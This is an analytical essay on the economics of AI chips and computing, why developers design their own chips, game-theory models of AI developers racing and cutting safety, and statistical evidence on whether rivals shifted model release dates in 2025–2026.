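Huang's figure is revenue, not profit, and Nvidia sells the equipment. The figure also looks high for a developer. Anthropic's revenue is $1.71 per dollar of computing, which at $10 billion a gigawatt would be about $17 billion per gigawatt. Part of Anthropic's computing goes to research, which doesn't earn revenue immediately.

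The rent figure may now be too low. Nvidia says rents for its B300 systems have risen by more than 60% since the systems were introduced, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

These values assume there is demand for the extra computing work. A developer with idle chips saves only electricity. If the yearly power bill is $1.3 billion, as Foxconn estimates, doing the same work with chips that are 10% more efficient saves about $120 million a year. The same improvement is therefore worth roughly eight times as much when computing is scarce as when it is plentiful.

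Computing is scarce at the moment, and larger efficiency gains are worth correspondingly more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis modelled Nvidia's Rubin as producing 39% more revenue and 42% more profit per gigawatt than the best GB300 setup.

### The value of three months

If $35 billion of chips last five years, each quarter of use costs $1.75 billion. A developer whose chips sit in boxes for three months loses that amount if the chips become obsolete on a fixed date. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) suggests that this condition partly holds, since the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years.

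But old chips can still earn money by running finished models. Customers renewing leases on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which date from 2022, have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. If a chip that starts three months late also retires three months late, the developer loses only the return on its money for that time. Investors charge 5.75 to 8.5% on most of the debt for Anthropic's TPUs. At those rates, a three-month delay on $35 billion costs about $0.5 to $0.75 billion.

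A faster design process is worth less than faster installation, because a developer has not yet bought the chips it is still designing and can use another company's chips in the meantime. If the new chip does 10% more work than the alternative at the same cost, finishing the design three months early gains 10% of a quarter's work, or $250 million per gigawatt at $10 billion a year. The $1.75 billion figure applies only if the chips would otherwise stand idle.

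### Why developers design their own chips

One reason is the supplier's profit. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. If the whole $35 billion for a gigawatt's chips went to Nvidia, about $26 billion of it would be above Nvidia's production costs. A developer with its own chip cannot save all of this, because it has to pay its own designers and usually a partner such as Broadcom, which also expects a profit. It also has to pay memory makers, and memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI.

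Amazon's experience suggests a smaller saving. McKay reports that Amazon claims its Trainium chips give customers 30 to 40% more performance per dollar than comparable GPUs. That would make the same work 23 to 29% cheaper for them, though Amazon may be keeping some of the saving as profit.

Designing its own chip makes financial sense only for a company that uses a lot of computing. If the design costs $1 billion and the finished chip costs 20% less than Nvidia's, the developer would save $7 billion per gigawatt and recover the design cost after about 140 megawatts. A company that needs only 20 megawatts would recover just $140 million. OpenAI aims to have 10 gigawatts of its own chips by 2029.

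Developers also want chips that suit their models. SiliconANGLE points out that an off-the-shelf accelerator may have more memory than a model needs, or slightly too little. But models change faster than chips, so a chip that fits one model too closely could be outdated when it arrives. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to run many kinds of language model, and SemiAnalysis disputes the description of it as specialised for OpenAI's models.

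A third motive is security of supply. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says that a company should not rely on another firm's GPUs for such an important component, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*. Broadcom earns money from custom chips, but Anthropic has described a similar worry. Anthropic depends on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing, and all three compete with it. It warns in its prospectus that they could favour their own products when they allocate capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

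A developer that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own design still has to compete for limited manufacturing capacity and fast memory. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, whoever designs them, and three companies make most of the fast memory.

Google has gone furthest with in-house chips. It uses its TPUs for its own models and also supplies them to others, including Anthropic. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own chips, Trainium and Maia. All three companies still depend on Nvidia, and Google and Microsoft already run its Rubin racks in their data centres.

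Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was building a chip team, and The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers* presents the project as a response to a chip shortage. The company wants to design chips and models together so that Claude runs faster and more efficiently. It will keep using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. Anthropic has no chip of its own yet. Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that it has held early talks with Samsung about manufacturing. Using Samsung would make Anthropic less dependent on TSMC.

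### Who keeps the gain

OpenAI's competitors will be able to buy the AMD processors that OpenAI's models improved. AMD can also keep part of the gain by raising the processors' price. OpenAI would then benefit mainly as a customer and, if it acquires the AMD shares it has been promised, as a shareholder.

OpenAI is keeping its Jalapeño chips for itself. Richard Ho told Axios that the company needs so many of them that he cannot imagine when it could sell any. OpenAI can keep the savings from the chips as profit or cut prices to win customers. Once its rivals' costs fall too, competition will tend to pass most of the benefit to users.

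Prices have fallen very quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

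Better chips explain only a small part of a 13-fold annual fall in costs. Chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year, which alone would cut the cost of the same work by a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of nearly nine has to come from better models, better software or lower profit margins. At that 13-fold rate, costs fall by 9% in two weeks, so a chip that does 10% more work per dollar puts a developer about two weeks ahead of the trend.

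That comparison applies to a fixed level of ability, and developers earn much of their money from their newest models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. A developer can therefore keep more of the benefit of better hardware by using it to offer a model that competitors cannot match. That advantage may not last long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less.

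Chip suppliers and owners also take a share of the gains from cheaper computing. Nvidia said in November 2026 that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, yet rents for its chips had risen. When chips are scarce, their owners can charge more for them even while users pay less for each answer.

### Why spending rises as computing gets cheaper

A lower unit cost reduces total spending only if use grows more slowly than the cost falls. McKay reports that OpenAI has seen demand rise 20-fold each time its models become ten times as efficient. Work that used to cost OpenAI $100 would then cost $10, and 20 times as much work would cost $200. If demand rose only fivefold, the bill would fall to $50.

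Economists call the first outcome the Jevons paradox, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) uses the term for the AI industry's growing computing bills. The 20-fold figure does not isolate the effect of price, because OpenAI's models also improved and its products reached more people, but it still helps explain why a developer with more efficient chips may want more chips rather than fewer. Once each answer costs less, the developer can afford uses that were too expensive before, such as agents that work for hours on one task.

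### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, ahead of a planned share listing, and updated it on 2 November. By then it had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of this is due before December 2030. About $70 billion is due in the next 12 months, and Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

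The third quarter's revenue of $17 billion equals $68 billion a year, and at that rate the first year's commitments would use up all of it. The other $377.5 billion due before December 2030 averages about $119 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by about 75% to cover that, before paying for staff or anything else. Two more quarters of 47% growth would more than double revenue, but growth has already slowed sharply from the quarter before.

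Some of the commitments may be avoidable. In the October version, Anthropic put its firm obligations since late 2025 at at least $417 billion and said cancellable or planned contracts could nearly double the total.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's compute commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Anthropic warns that growing more slowly than it expects could strain its finances, because customers mostly pay for what they use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

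Ordering less computing is risky too. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter, demand exceeded what it had booked, so it secured $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts at much higher prices. This was the main reason it made an operating loss. A faster kernel would have been especially valuable then because it could have replaced some of that expensive computing.

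Fixed bills therefore encourage a developer to turn computing into revenue quickly, but some delays cost more than others. Suppose a developer earns $6 billion a month and has a new model that would raise this by 10%. If it holds the model back for a month, its chips still earn $6 billion by serving the old one, so it loses only the extra $600 million. A new data centre that stands empty for a month earns nothing, and the developer still has to pay for it.

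### If people alone had designed the chips

A chip that does 10% more work per watt is worth the same whoever designed it. Google and Amazon built their own chips before language models could contribute much to the design, for the same reasons OpenAI gives now.

Most of the incentive to build Jalapeño would probably exist without the AI models' circuit rewrites. In OpenAI's tests, the chip did at least 1.5 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems. If a gigawatt of those systems rents for $10 billion a year, the extra work from a gigawatt of Jalapeño is worth about $5 billion a year at the same prices. By the earlier estimates, the rewrites made the chip perhaps 4% better, and at most 12%. Without them, the extra work would be worth perhaps $4.4 billion a year, and at least $3.4 billion.

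AI may also have made the chip available sooner. If it saved three months, OpenAI gets a one-time gain equal to a quarter of the chip's annual advantage, or about $1.25 billion for each gigawatt it would have installed by then. It will have few of the chips at first, so the actual gain is probably much smaller. Developers can also save three months without using AI to design chips. Nvidia says its new DSX POD system, which moves assembly and testing from the building site to the factory, can cut the time between equipment arriving and doing its first useful work from four or five months to about one.

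AI could change the incentive more by making chip design affordable for more companies. If a design costs $200 million instead of $1 billion, a chip that saves 20% pays for itself after about 30 megawatts instead of 140. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Ho says AI let a smaller team of good engineers work faster and better, and other companies have asked OpenAI how it did this. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic plans to build simulations in which Claude can learn to test chip designs.

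Research provides the stronger of the incentives that depend on AI itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Most of that work can be done on human-designed chips.

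## When rivalry makes developers hurry

In theory, rivalry makes a developer hurry when a close competitor could take its customers and keep them. The pressure is weaker when the competitor is far behind, when customers can easily switch back, or when waiting lets a developer learn from competitors' mistakes. Better chips add to the pressure if only the leader has them, but reduce it if every developer soon gets them.

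### A launch-date game

A developer with a working model can release it now or spend more time testing it. More testing means fewer faults, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this choice for two firms. The example below applies their formulas to invented numbers for two hypothetical firms, Larch from earlier and a rival called Rowan.

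- A sound model earns $1 billion in the first period and $2 billion in the second, which lasts longer. This is the total for the whole market.
- The two models are so similar that either both have a serious fault or neither does. The chance of a fault is 50%.
- Launching a faulty model in the first period costs $1.2 billion in total, and its maker then withdraws it.
- A firm that waits will find any fault by testing, and launches in the second period only if its model is sound.
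- Firms that launch together share profits and losses equally. A firm that launches alone in the first period keeps 75% of the market in the second.

If both wait, each has a 50% chance of earning $1 billion, an average of $0.5 billion. If both launch early, each earns $1.5 billion with sound models and loses $0.6 billion with faulty ones, an average of $0.45 billion. If only Larch launches early, it earns $2.5 billion or loses $1.2 billion, an average of $0.65 billion, while Rowan averages $0.25 billion.

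| Average profit | Rowan waits | Rowan launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Larch waits | $0.50 billion each | Larch $0.25 billion, Rowan $0.65 billion |
| Larch launches early | Larch $0.65 billion, Rowan $0.25 billion | $0.45 billion each |

Larch and Rowan each earn more by launching early, whatever the other does. Both therefore launch early, although each would have earned more if both had waited. A promise to wait would not help unless someone could enforce it, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

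Both firms launch early if a firm that launches first would keep more than 60% of the market, and both wait if it would keep less than 55%. Between those shares, each firm wants to do whatever the other does, so they wait if they trust each other and launch early if they don't. Choi and colleagues call the rush caused by distrust a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

### How pre-emption uses up the prize

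Real firms can choose from many launch dates, which can make the rush worse. Suppose launching first in December is worth $10 billion and launching second is worth $6 billion. Each firm would then rather launch in November, just before its rival, and for the same reason would rather launch in October than in November. The product is less finished with each earlier date, so being first is worth less. The firms stop moving their launches earlier when launching first is worth no more than launching second, and by then they have lost the whole $4 billion advantage of being first.

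Economists call this pre-emption. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed that when two firms are deciding when to adopt a new technology, the threat of pre-emption makes the leader's and the follower's profits equal. They also showed that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait for the late date that suits them best. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) had described a similar trade-off, in which a firm that waits may pay less for the technology but loses profits to a rival that already has it.

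Fudenberg and Tirole contrast their result with models in which firms commit to a date in advance and always adopt at different times. Pre-emption seems to describe AI releases better, since a developer can bring a launch forward at short notice.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The launch-date game counts only the firms' own losses from a fault. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, consider a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, in which a mistake could be a disaster for everyone. Their model has four steps:

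1. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing the race as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

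Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level. A team that lowers it slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, the two effects balance at

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. With µ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

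If everyone's capability is public, the leader knows how far ahead it is and chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is a full point ahead chooses a safety level of 1, which means it takes every precaution.

The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

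| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, the risk rises with more teams, more enmity and more information. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information surprising. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, while teams that know every team's capability take risks when the race is close.

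Extra teams do not always raise the risk. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### Which assumptions drive the results

The danger of public information depends largely on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that lets luck affect who wins. A team whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time when "decisiveness", which measures how much a lead matters, is 1, and 99% of the time when it is 10. Under this rule, public information was safer than private information except when small leads were highly decisive. Teams that learn they are far apart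 compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger from teams that learn they are close.

Teams can also hurry because they wrongly believe a rival is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's remark that he would not have supported the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

In the original model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, so no team can respond when another slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out this limitation and study two firms that can watch each other. At high levels of risk, each firm wants to stop if the other does. Both stop by a predictable point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but they may both continue until disaster if they find out too slowly.

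*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Firms can keep to a safe pace only if the risk of disaster outweighs the profit growth they give up by slowing down together. Racing forever stops being stable once the risk outweighs the profit growth one firm would lose by slowing down alone. Between these limits, either outcome can last, and firms' expectations help determine which one does. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 from its own full-speed progress and shrink at a rate of 1 from its rival's, and the safe speed is half of full speed. The limits are then disaster rates of 0.5 and 1.

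*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which a leader that slows down lowers the risk to itself and so has a selfish reason for restraint. In the 2025 paper's model, a disaster harms both sides equally whoever causes it, so only the fear of coming second affects the choice between leading and following.

The assumption that one winner takes everything is probably the least realistic one for ordinary product launches. Several AI developers earn billions of dollars at the same time, and a developer that launches second can still win customers with its next model.

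### Why some firms do not hurry

Competition can make some firms try less hard. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found in *Competition and Innovation* that innovation rises and then falls as competition gets fiercer, a pattern known as the inverted U. They argue that competition spurs firms that are level with each other but discourages those that are behind.

Suppose a leader earns $5 billion, a firm that is behind earns nothing, and two level firms earn $2 billion each. A price war then cuts the level firms' profits to $0.5 billion each. Pulling ahead now adds $4.5 billion to a level firm's profits instead of $3 billion, so level firms try harder. Catching up now adds only $0.5 billion to the profits of a firm that is behind, instead of $2 billion, so it may give up. Aghion and colleagues tested their predictions on UK firms' patents, and the data fitted well. But patents measure invention,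 and a firm that invents more does not necessarily release its products with less testing.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argue in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a very small head start can make rivals give up if they cannot leapfrog the leader. The leader can then slow down. In AI, a new training method could let a follower leapfrog the leader, so followers have more reason to keep trying and leaders have less reason to slow down.

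People who fall behind sometimes take more risks rather than give up. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and fear of falling behind was one of the reasons they chose the unsafe option. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, suggests that a follower close behind a bitter rival will gamble on a risky technology, while a weaker or less hostile follower will hold back unless it catches up.

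Customers' reactions to faults can also deter firms from rushing. In the launch-date game, a fault cost $1.2 billion. If customers reacted badly enough to raise that cost above $2 billion, both firms would wait, even though a firm that launched early would still keep 75% of the later market.

A follower may also wait to learn from the leader. Suppose testing finds only half of all faults, an early firm keeps just 52% of the later market, and a fault costs twice as much in the longer second period. If Larch launches early, Rowan averages $0.48 billion by waiting and $0.45 billion by launching early too. Rowan does better by waiting because it can see whether Larch's model fails before launching its own. Larch still launches early because it averages $0.42 billion by doing so, compared with only $0.05 billion if both firms wait and rely on poor tests.

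Firms that follow the leader can copy its successes as well as avoid its failures. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep customers with the first firm. Choi and colleagues think early firms have more of an advantage, because users' corrections help improve a model and an AI agent that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace.

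### Adding better chips to the model

A hardware feedback loop can lengthen or shorten a developer's lead, depending on whether its rivals get the new hardware too. Suppose one developer, Larch, is six months ahead of another, Rowan, and Larch's AI designs a chip that makes research 20% faster. If only Larch has the chip, it does 14.4 months' worth of work in the next year while Rowan does 12, so its lead grows to 8.4 months at Rowan's pace. If Rowan can buy the same chip, Larch's lead shrinks to five months, because Rowan can now do six months' worth of work in that time.

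In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning the main commercial prize by about 1.08, so with two developers, a six-month lead gives the leader a 61% chance. The exclusive chip would raise this to 65%, and the shared chip would lower it to 59%.

These differences are modest, and the documented gains from AI-designed hardware are far smaller than 20%. If a better kernel sped up all of Larch's research by 1%, its lead would grow by about four days in a year.

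A loop strong enough to double every lead would matter much more. In Gan's formula, doubling every lead has the same effect on the odds as making each month of lead count twice as much. Gan calculated the effect on a race between three developers, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months in the basic version, 14.6 if leads count twice as much and 29.4 if they count half as much. Gan fitted the model to an assumed 18 months, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

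Some pressure to hurry remains even when the chips reach every developer, because each still keeps its own research secret. In Gan's model, developers slow to the pace that is best for them as a group if they all publish their findings at once, or if a common rule limits the share of computing each puts into research. Cheaper computing also gives every developer more resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that more resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities.

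The loop also gives developers more reason to finish a model early than to release it early. Larch can use an unreleased model to design chips, and its researchers cannot use the chips that serve customers. An early release helps the loop mainly by bringing in revenue and data from users. If a release also lets Rowan copy Larch's methods, Larch may prefer to keep its best model to itself for a while. But secrecy can make rivals hurry too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay between building a model and deploying it makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

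### How to tell whether leads are growing

The two possibilities, a growing lead for one developer or gains that spread to all, should look different over several generations of chips:

| Observation | If better chips extend the lead | If the gains spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leader and its nearest rival | Grows with each generation of chips | Stays the same or shrinks |
| Time until rivals have an equally good chip | Longer than the leader needs to build its next one | Shorter |
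| Cost of the same computing work | Stays lower for the leader | Falls for everyone at about the same time |
| Time needed to design a chip | Falls fastest for the developer with the best models | Falls at a similar rate for all |
| Factory capacity | The leader books a growing share | Rivals can still get the chips they need |

A growing gap would not by itself show that chips were the cause, since better software or more money could have the same effect. Timing would help identify the cause, because if hardware is responsible, the leader's research should speed up after its new chips arrive in large numbers. For Jalapeño, that cannot happen before 2027. Anthropic had no chip of its own in 2026, so its faster progress that year must have had other causes.

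A company that expected better chips to give it a growing lead would have good reason to keep the chips and its design methods to itself. OpenAI is keeping its Jalapeño chip for itself, but it has also improved AMD's processors and plans to sell a chip-design model with Synopsys. Google supplies its TPUs to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Both companies apparently value the revenue, or a stronger supplier, more than any lead they would gain by withholding their technology.

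## How competition has shaped the timing of model releases

AI developers clearly watch each other's launches, but there is little evidence of how much competition has shifted any particular release date. The best-supported case is OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which probably came out less than three weeks early. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic twice launched models on the same day, which could easily be a coincidence. None of these launches has a documented link to better hardware.

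### Evidence that a rival moved a launch

A rival has moved a launch if the model came out on a different date from the one its developer would otherwise have chosen. Nobody can observe that other date, so we have to rely on indirect evidence:

- **An earlier plan.** If the developer set a date before the rival acted, we can compare it with the actual launch. This is the best evidence.
- **An internal message.** A memo can show what managers wanted, though they may exaggerate a threat to motivate their staff.
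- **A participant's account.** People who took part know the reasons, but they may misremember them or prefer a flattering version.
- **A pattern beyond chance.** If launches coincide more often than independent schedules would, the developers are reacting either to each other or to something that affects them all.

A model takes months to build, so a rival's surprise launch can only change the date of a model that is nearly finished.

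| Launch | Possible trigger | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, early 2023 | ChatGPT | A participant's later account | Good for a reaction, weak on its size |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google's conference | The date alone | Weak |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | An earlier plan | Good evidence against a move |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Gemini 3 | A memo, press reports and a partial denial | Moderate, for a small move |
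| OpenAI and Anthropic, 5 February and 22 September 2026 | Each other | A possible pattern | Weak |
| Several developers, 9 to 18 November 2026 | Each other | A possible pattern | Weak |

### ChatGPT and Google's Bard

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google responded with an internal "code red", announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and opened it to the public in March. Almost three years later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company had already had a chatbot when ChatGPT launched, but it "still had a lot of issues". In a different world, he said, Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

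According to Pichai, Google was already planning a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared but did not think its own was ready. It is less clear how much earlier Bard came out as a result. If Pichai meant that Google would otherwise have released its chatbot a few months after ChatGPT, that is about when Bard did appear, but if he meant a few months after Bard's actual launch, ChatGPT brought the release forward by months.

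Bard's early mistakes do not prove that Google rushed its launch. Google's AI search summaries told users to eat glue and rocks in 2024, long after the first rush to release chatbots, so an embarrassing fault is not a reliable sign of a hurried launch.

### GPT-4o and the response to DeepSeek

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Google announces the conference dates well in advance, so OpenAI could easily have chosen the day to take attention away from Google. If OpenAI had picked one of the quarter's roughly 65 weekdays at random, the chance of choosing that day would have been about 1.5%. The chance of picking a date that looked suspicious was higher, because people would have been just as suspicious of a launch on the day of the conference, the day after, or close to another rival's event.

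Even if OpenAI chose the day because of Google, we cannot tell whether it hurried, because it might have finished the model earlier and held it back until then.

Release dates alone are much weaker evidence of a response to a competitor than release dates compared with earlier plans. On 17 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company planned to release o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in about two weeks. Three days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which attracted wide attention because DeepSeek had reportedly spent so little on training. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1, on 31 January, as Altman had planned before R1 came out.

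On 27 January Altman, who runs OpenAI, also wrote that the company would bring some releases forward because of the new competition. He did not say which releases or when OpenAI had originally planned them, so we cannot check whether this happened.

### GPT-5.2 and the second "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. According to Goldman, who cites The Information, Altman promised in the memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Press reports said that OpenAI had originally planned to launch it later in December.

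*OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, as saying that the code red "helps with the release" of GPT-5.2 but was not the reason the model was coming out that week. Simo said OpenAI had been working on it for many months. Customers such as Notion and Shopify had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished a version of it before the code red memo.

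That makes it very unlikely that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 because of the code red, but OpenAI could still have released a finished model sooner than planned. The customers' tests also don't show that the model was ready before Gemini 3. If "several weeks" means three, testing began on about 20 November, two days after Google's launch.

Altman and Simo both had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman wanted his staff to feel some urgency, while Simo was speaking on the day of a new lawsuit over ChatGPT's effects on a troubled user, a bad time to admit to rushing a product. If the press reports are right, OpenAI moved the launch by at most 20 days, the time between 11 and 31 December.

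As part of the code red, OpenAI also postponed its advertising plans and other projects to put more people and computing power into ChatGPT. Competition can therefore delay some products while speeding up others.

### Testing whether shared launch days are a coincidence

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. We need to know how many shared dates to expect by chance before we can judge whether two are surprising.

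Suppose that one developer launches models on *a* of the *N* days in a period, and another on *b* of them. If their schedules are unrelated, each of the second developer's launch days has a chance of *a* ÷ *N* of matching one of the first developer's. The expected number of shared days is therefore

a × b ÷ N

The calculation should use launch days rather than models, because OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July but only had to choose one date.

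The launch dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and endoflife.date, a website that tracks software versions, except for the date of Anthropic's November launch, which comes from TecAdmin (2026), a technology site. The list covers 1 January to 18 November 2026 (46 weeks). It leaves out audio, image and cybersecurity models, models that only selected organisations could use, and two routine updates to ChatGPT's default model.

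| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | 5, 17 | 5 |
| March | None | 5, 17 |
| April | 16 | 23 |
| May | 28 | None |
| June | 9, 30 | None |
| July | 24 | 9 |
| September | 1, 22, 28 | 3, 22, 29 |
| October | 7 | 26 |
| November | 9 | 17 |

Over 322 days, Anthropic launched models on 12 days and OpenAI on 10. If the dates were random, the companies would share 12 × 10 ÷ 322 = 0.37 launch days on average, and would share two or more only about 5% of the time. But neither company launched a model on a weekend, and counting only the 230 weekdays raises the average to 0.52.

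The companies also prefer the same weekdays. Eight of Anthropic's launch days and nine of OpenAI's were Tuesdays or Thursdays. To allow for this, we can apply the formula to each weekday separately, with 46 of each in the period:

- Mondays: 2 × 1 ÷ 46 = 0.04
- Tuesdays: 5 × 4 ÷ 46 = 0.43
- Thursdays: 3 × 5 ÷ 46 = 0.33

OpenAI had no launches on a Wednesday or Friday, so the total is 0.80.

| Assumption | Expected shared days | Chance of two or more |
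|---|---|---|
| Every day is equally likely | 0.37 | 5% |
| Every weekday is equally likely | 0.52 | 9% |
| Each company keeps its weekday habits | 0.80 | 18% |

This result would occur by chance 18% of the time, so it is weak evidence. The two ChatGPT updates also fell on Tuesdays, and including them would raise the expected number of same-day pairs to about 1.0. Counting near misses gives a similar result. Four pairs of launches were no more than two days apart, including the two same-day pairs, compared with an expected 2.2.

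Busy months also make coincidences more likely. In September each company had three launch days among 22 weekdays, so we would expect 0.41 shared days by chance in that month alone. But rivalry might be the reason both were so busy in September, and the test can't distinguish a shared busy season from one company reacting to the other. With so few launches, it could also miss a real effect. The table would look the same if OpenAI had deliberately matched one of Anthropic's dates and hit the other by accident.

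Public statements about plans give a little evidence of whether competition affected the timing of the September launches. On 1 September, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, OpenAI said it would soon release GPT-6 Astra broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI released Astra two days later. It had evidently finished the model already, so Fable 5.1 could have affected only the timing of the announcement or the last few days before release.

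That month, Anthropic's Mike Krieger also promised Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within weeks, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic released them on 28 September and 7 October, as promised. Sonnet 5.5 came out one day before OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but Anthropic had already announced it was coming.

### Ten days in November 2026

TecAdmin lists eight models from four companies between 9 and 18 November:

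| Date | Company | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

Such clusters of launches are normal when companies launch this often, though TecAdmin describes OpenAI's launch as an answer to the others. If Google has about as many launch days as OpenAI, a given ten-day period would include at least one launch from each of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about 2.3% of the time. The 46 weeks contain 32 separate ten-day periods, so we would expect 0.7 such clusters by chance, and more if a cluster can begin on any day. Learn Prompting's *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim* describes a tighter cluster earlier that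 year, when the same three companies all launched models between 1 and 3 September.

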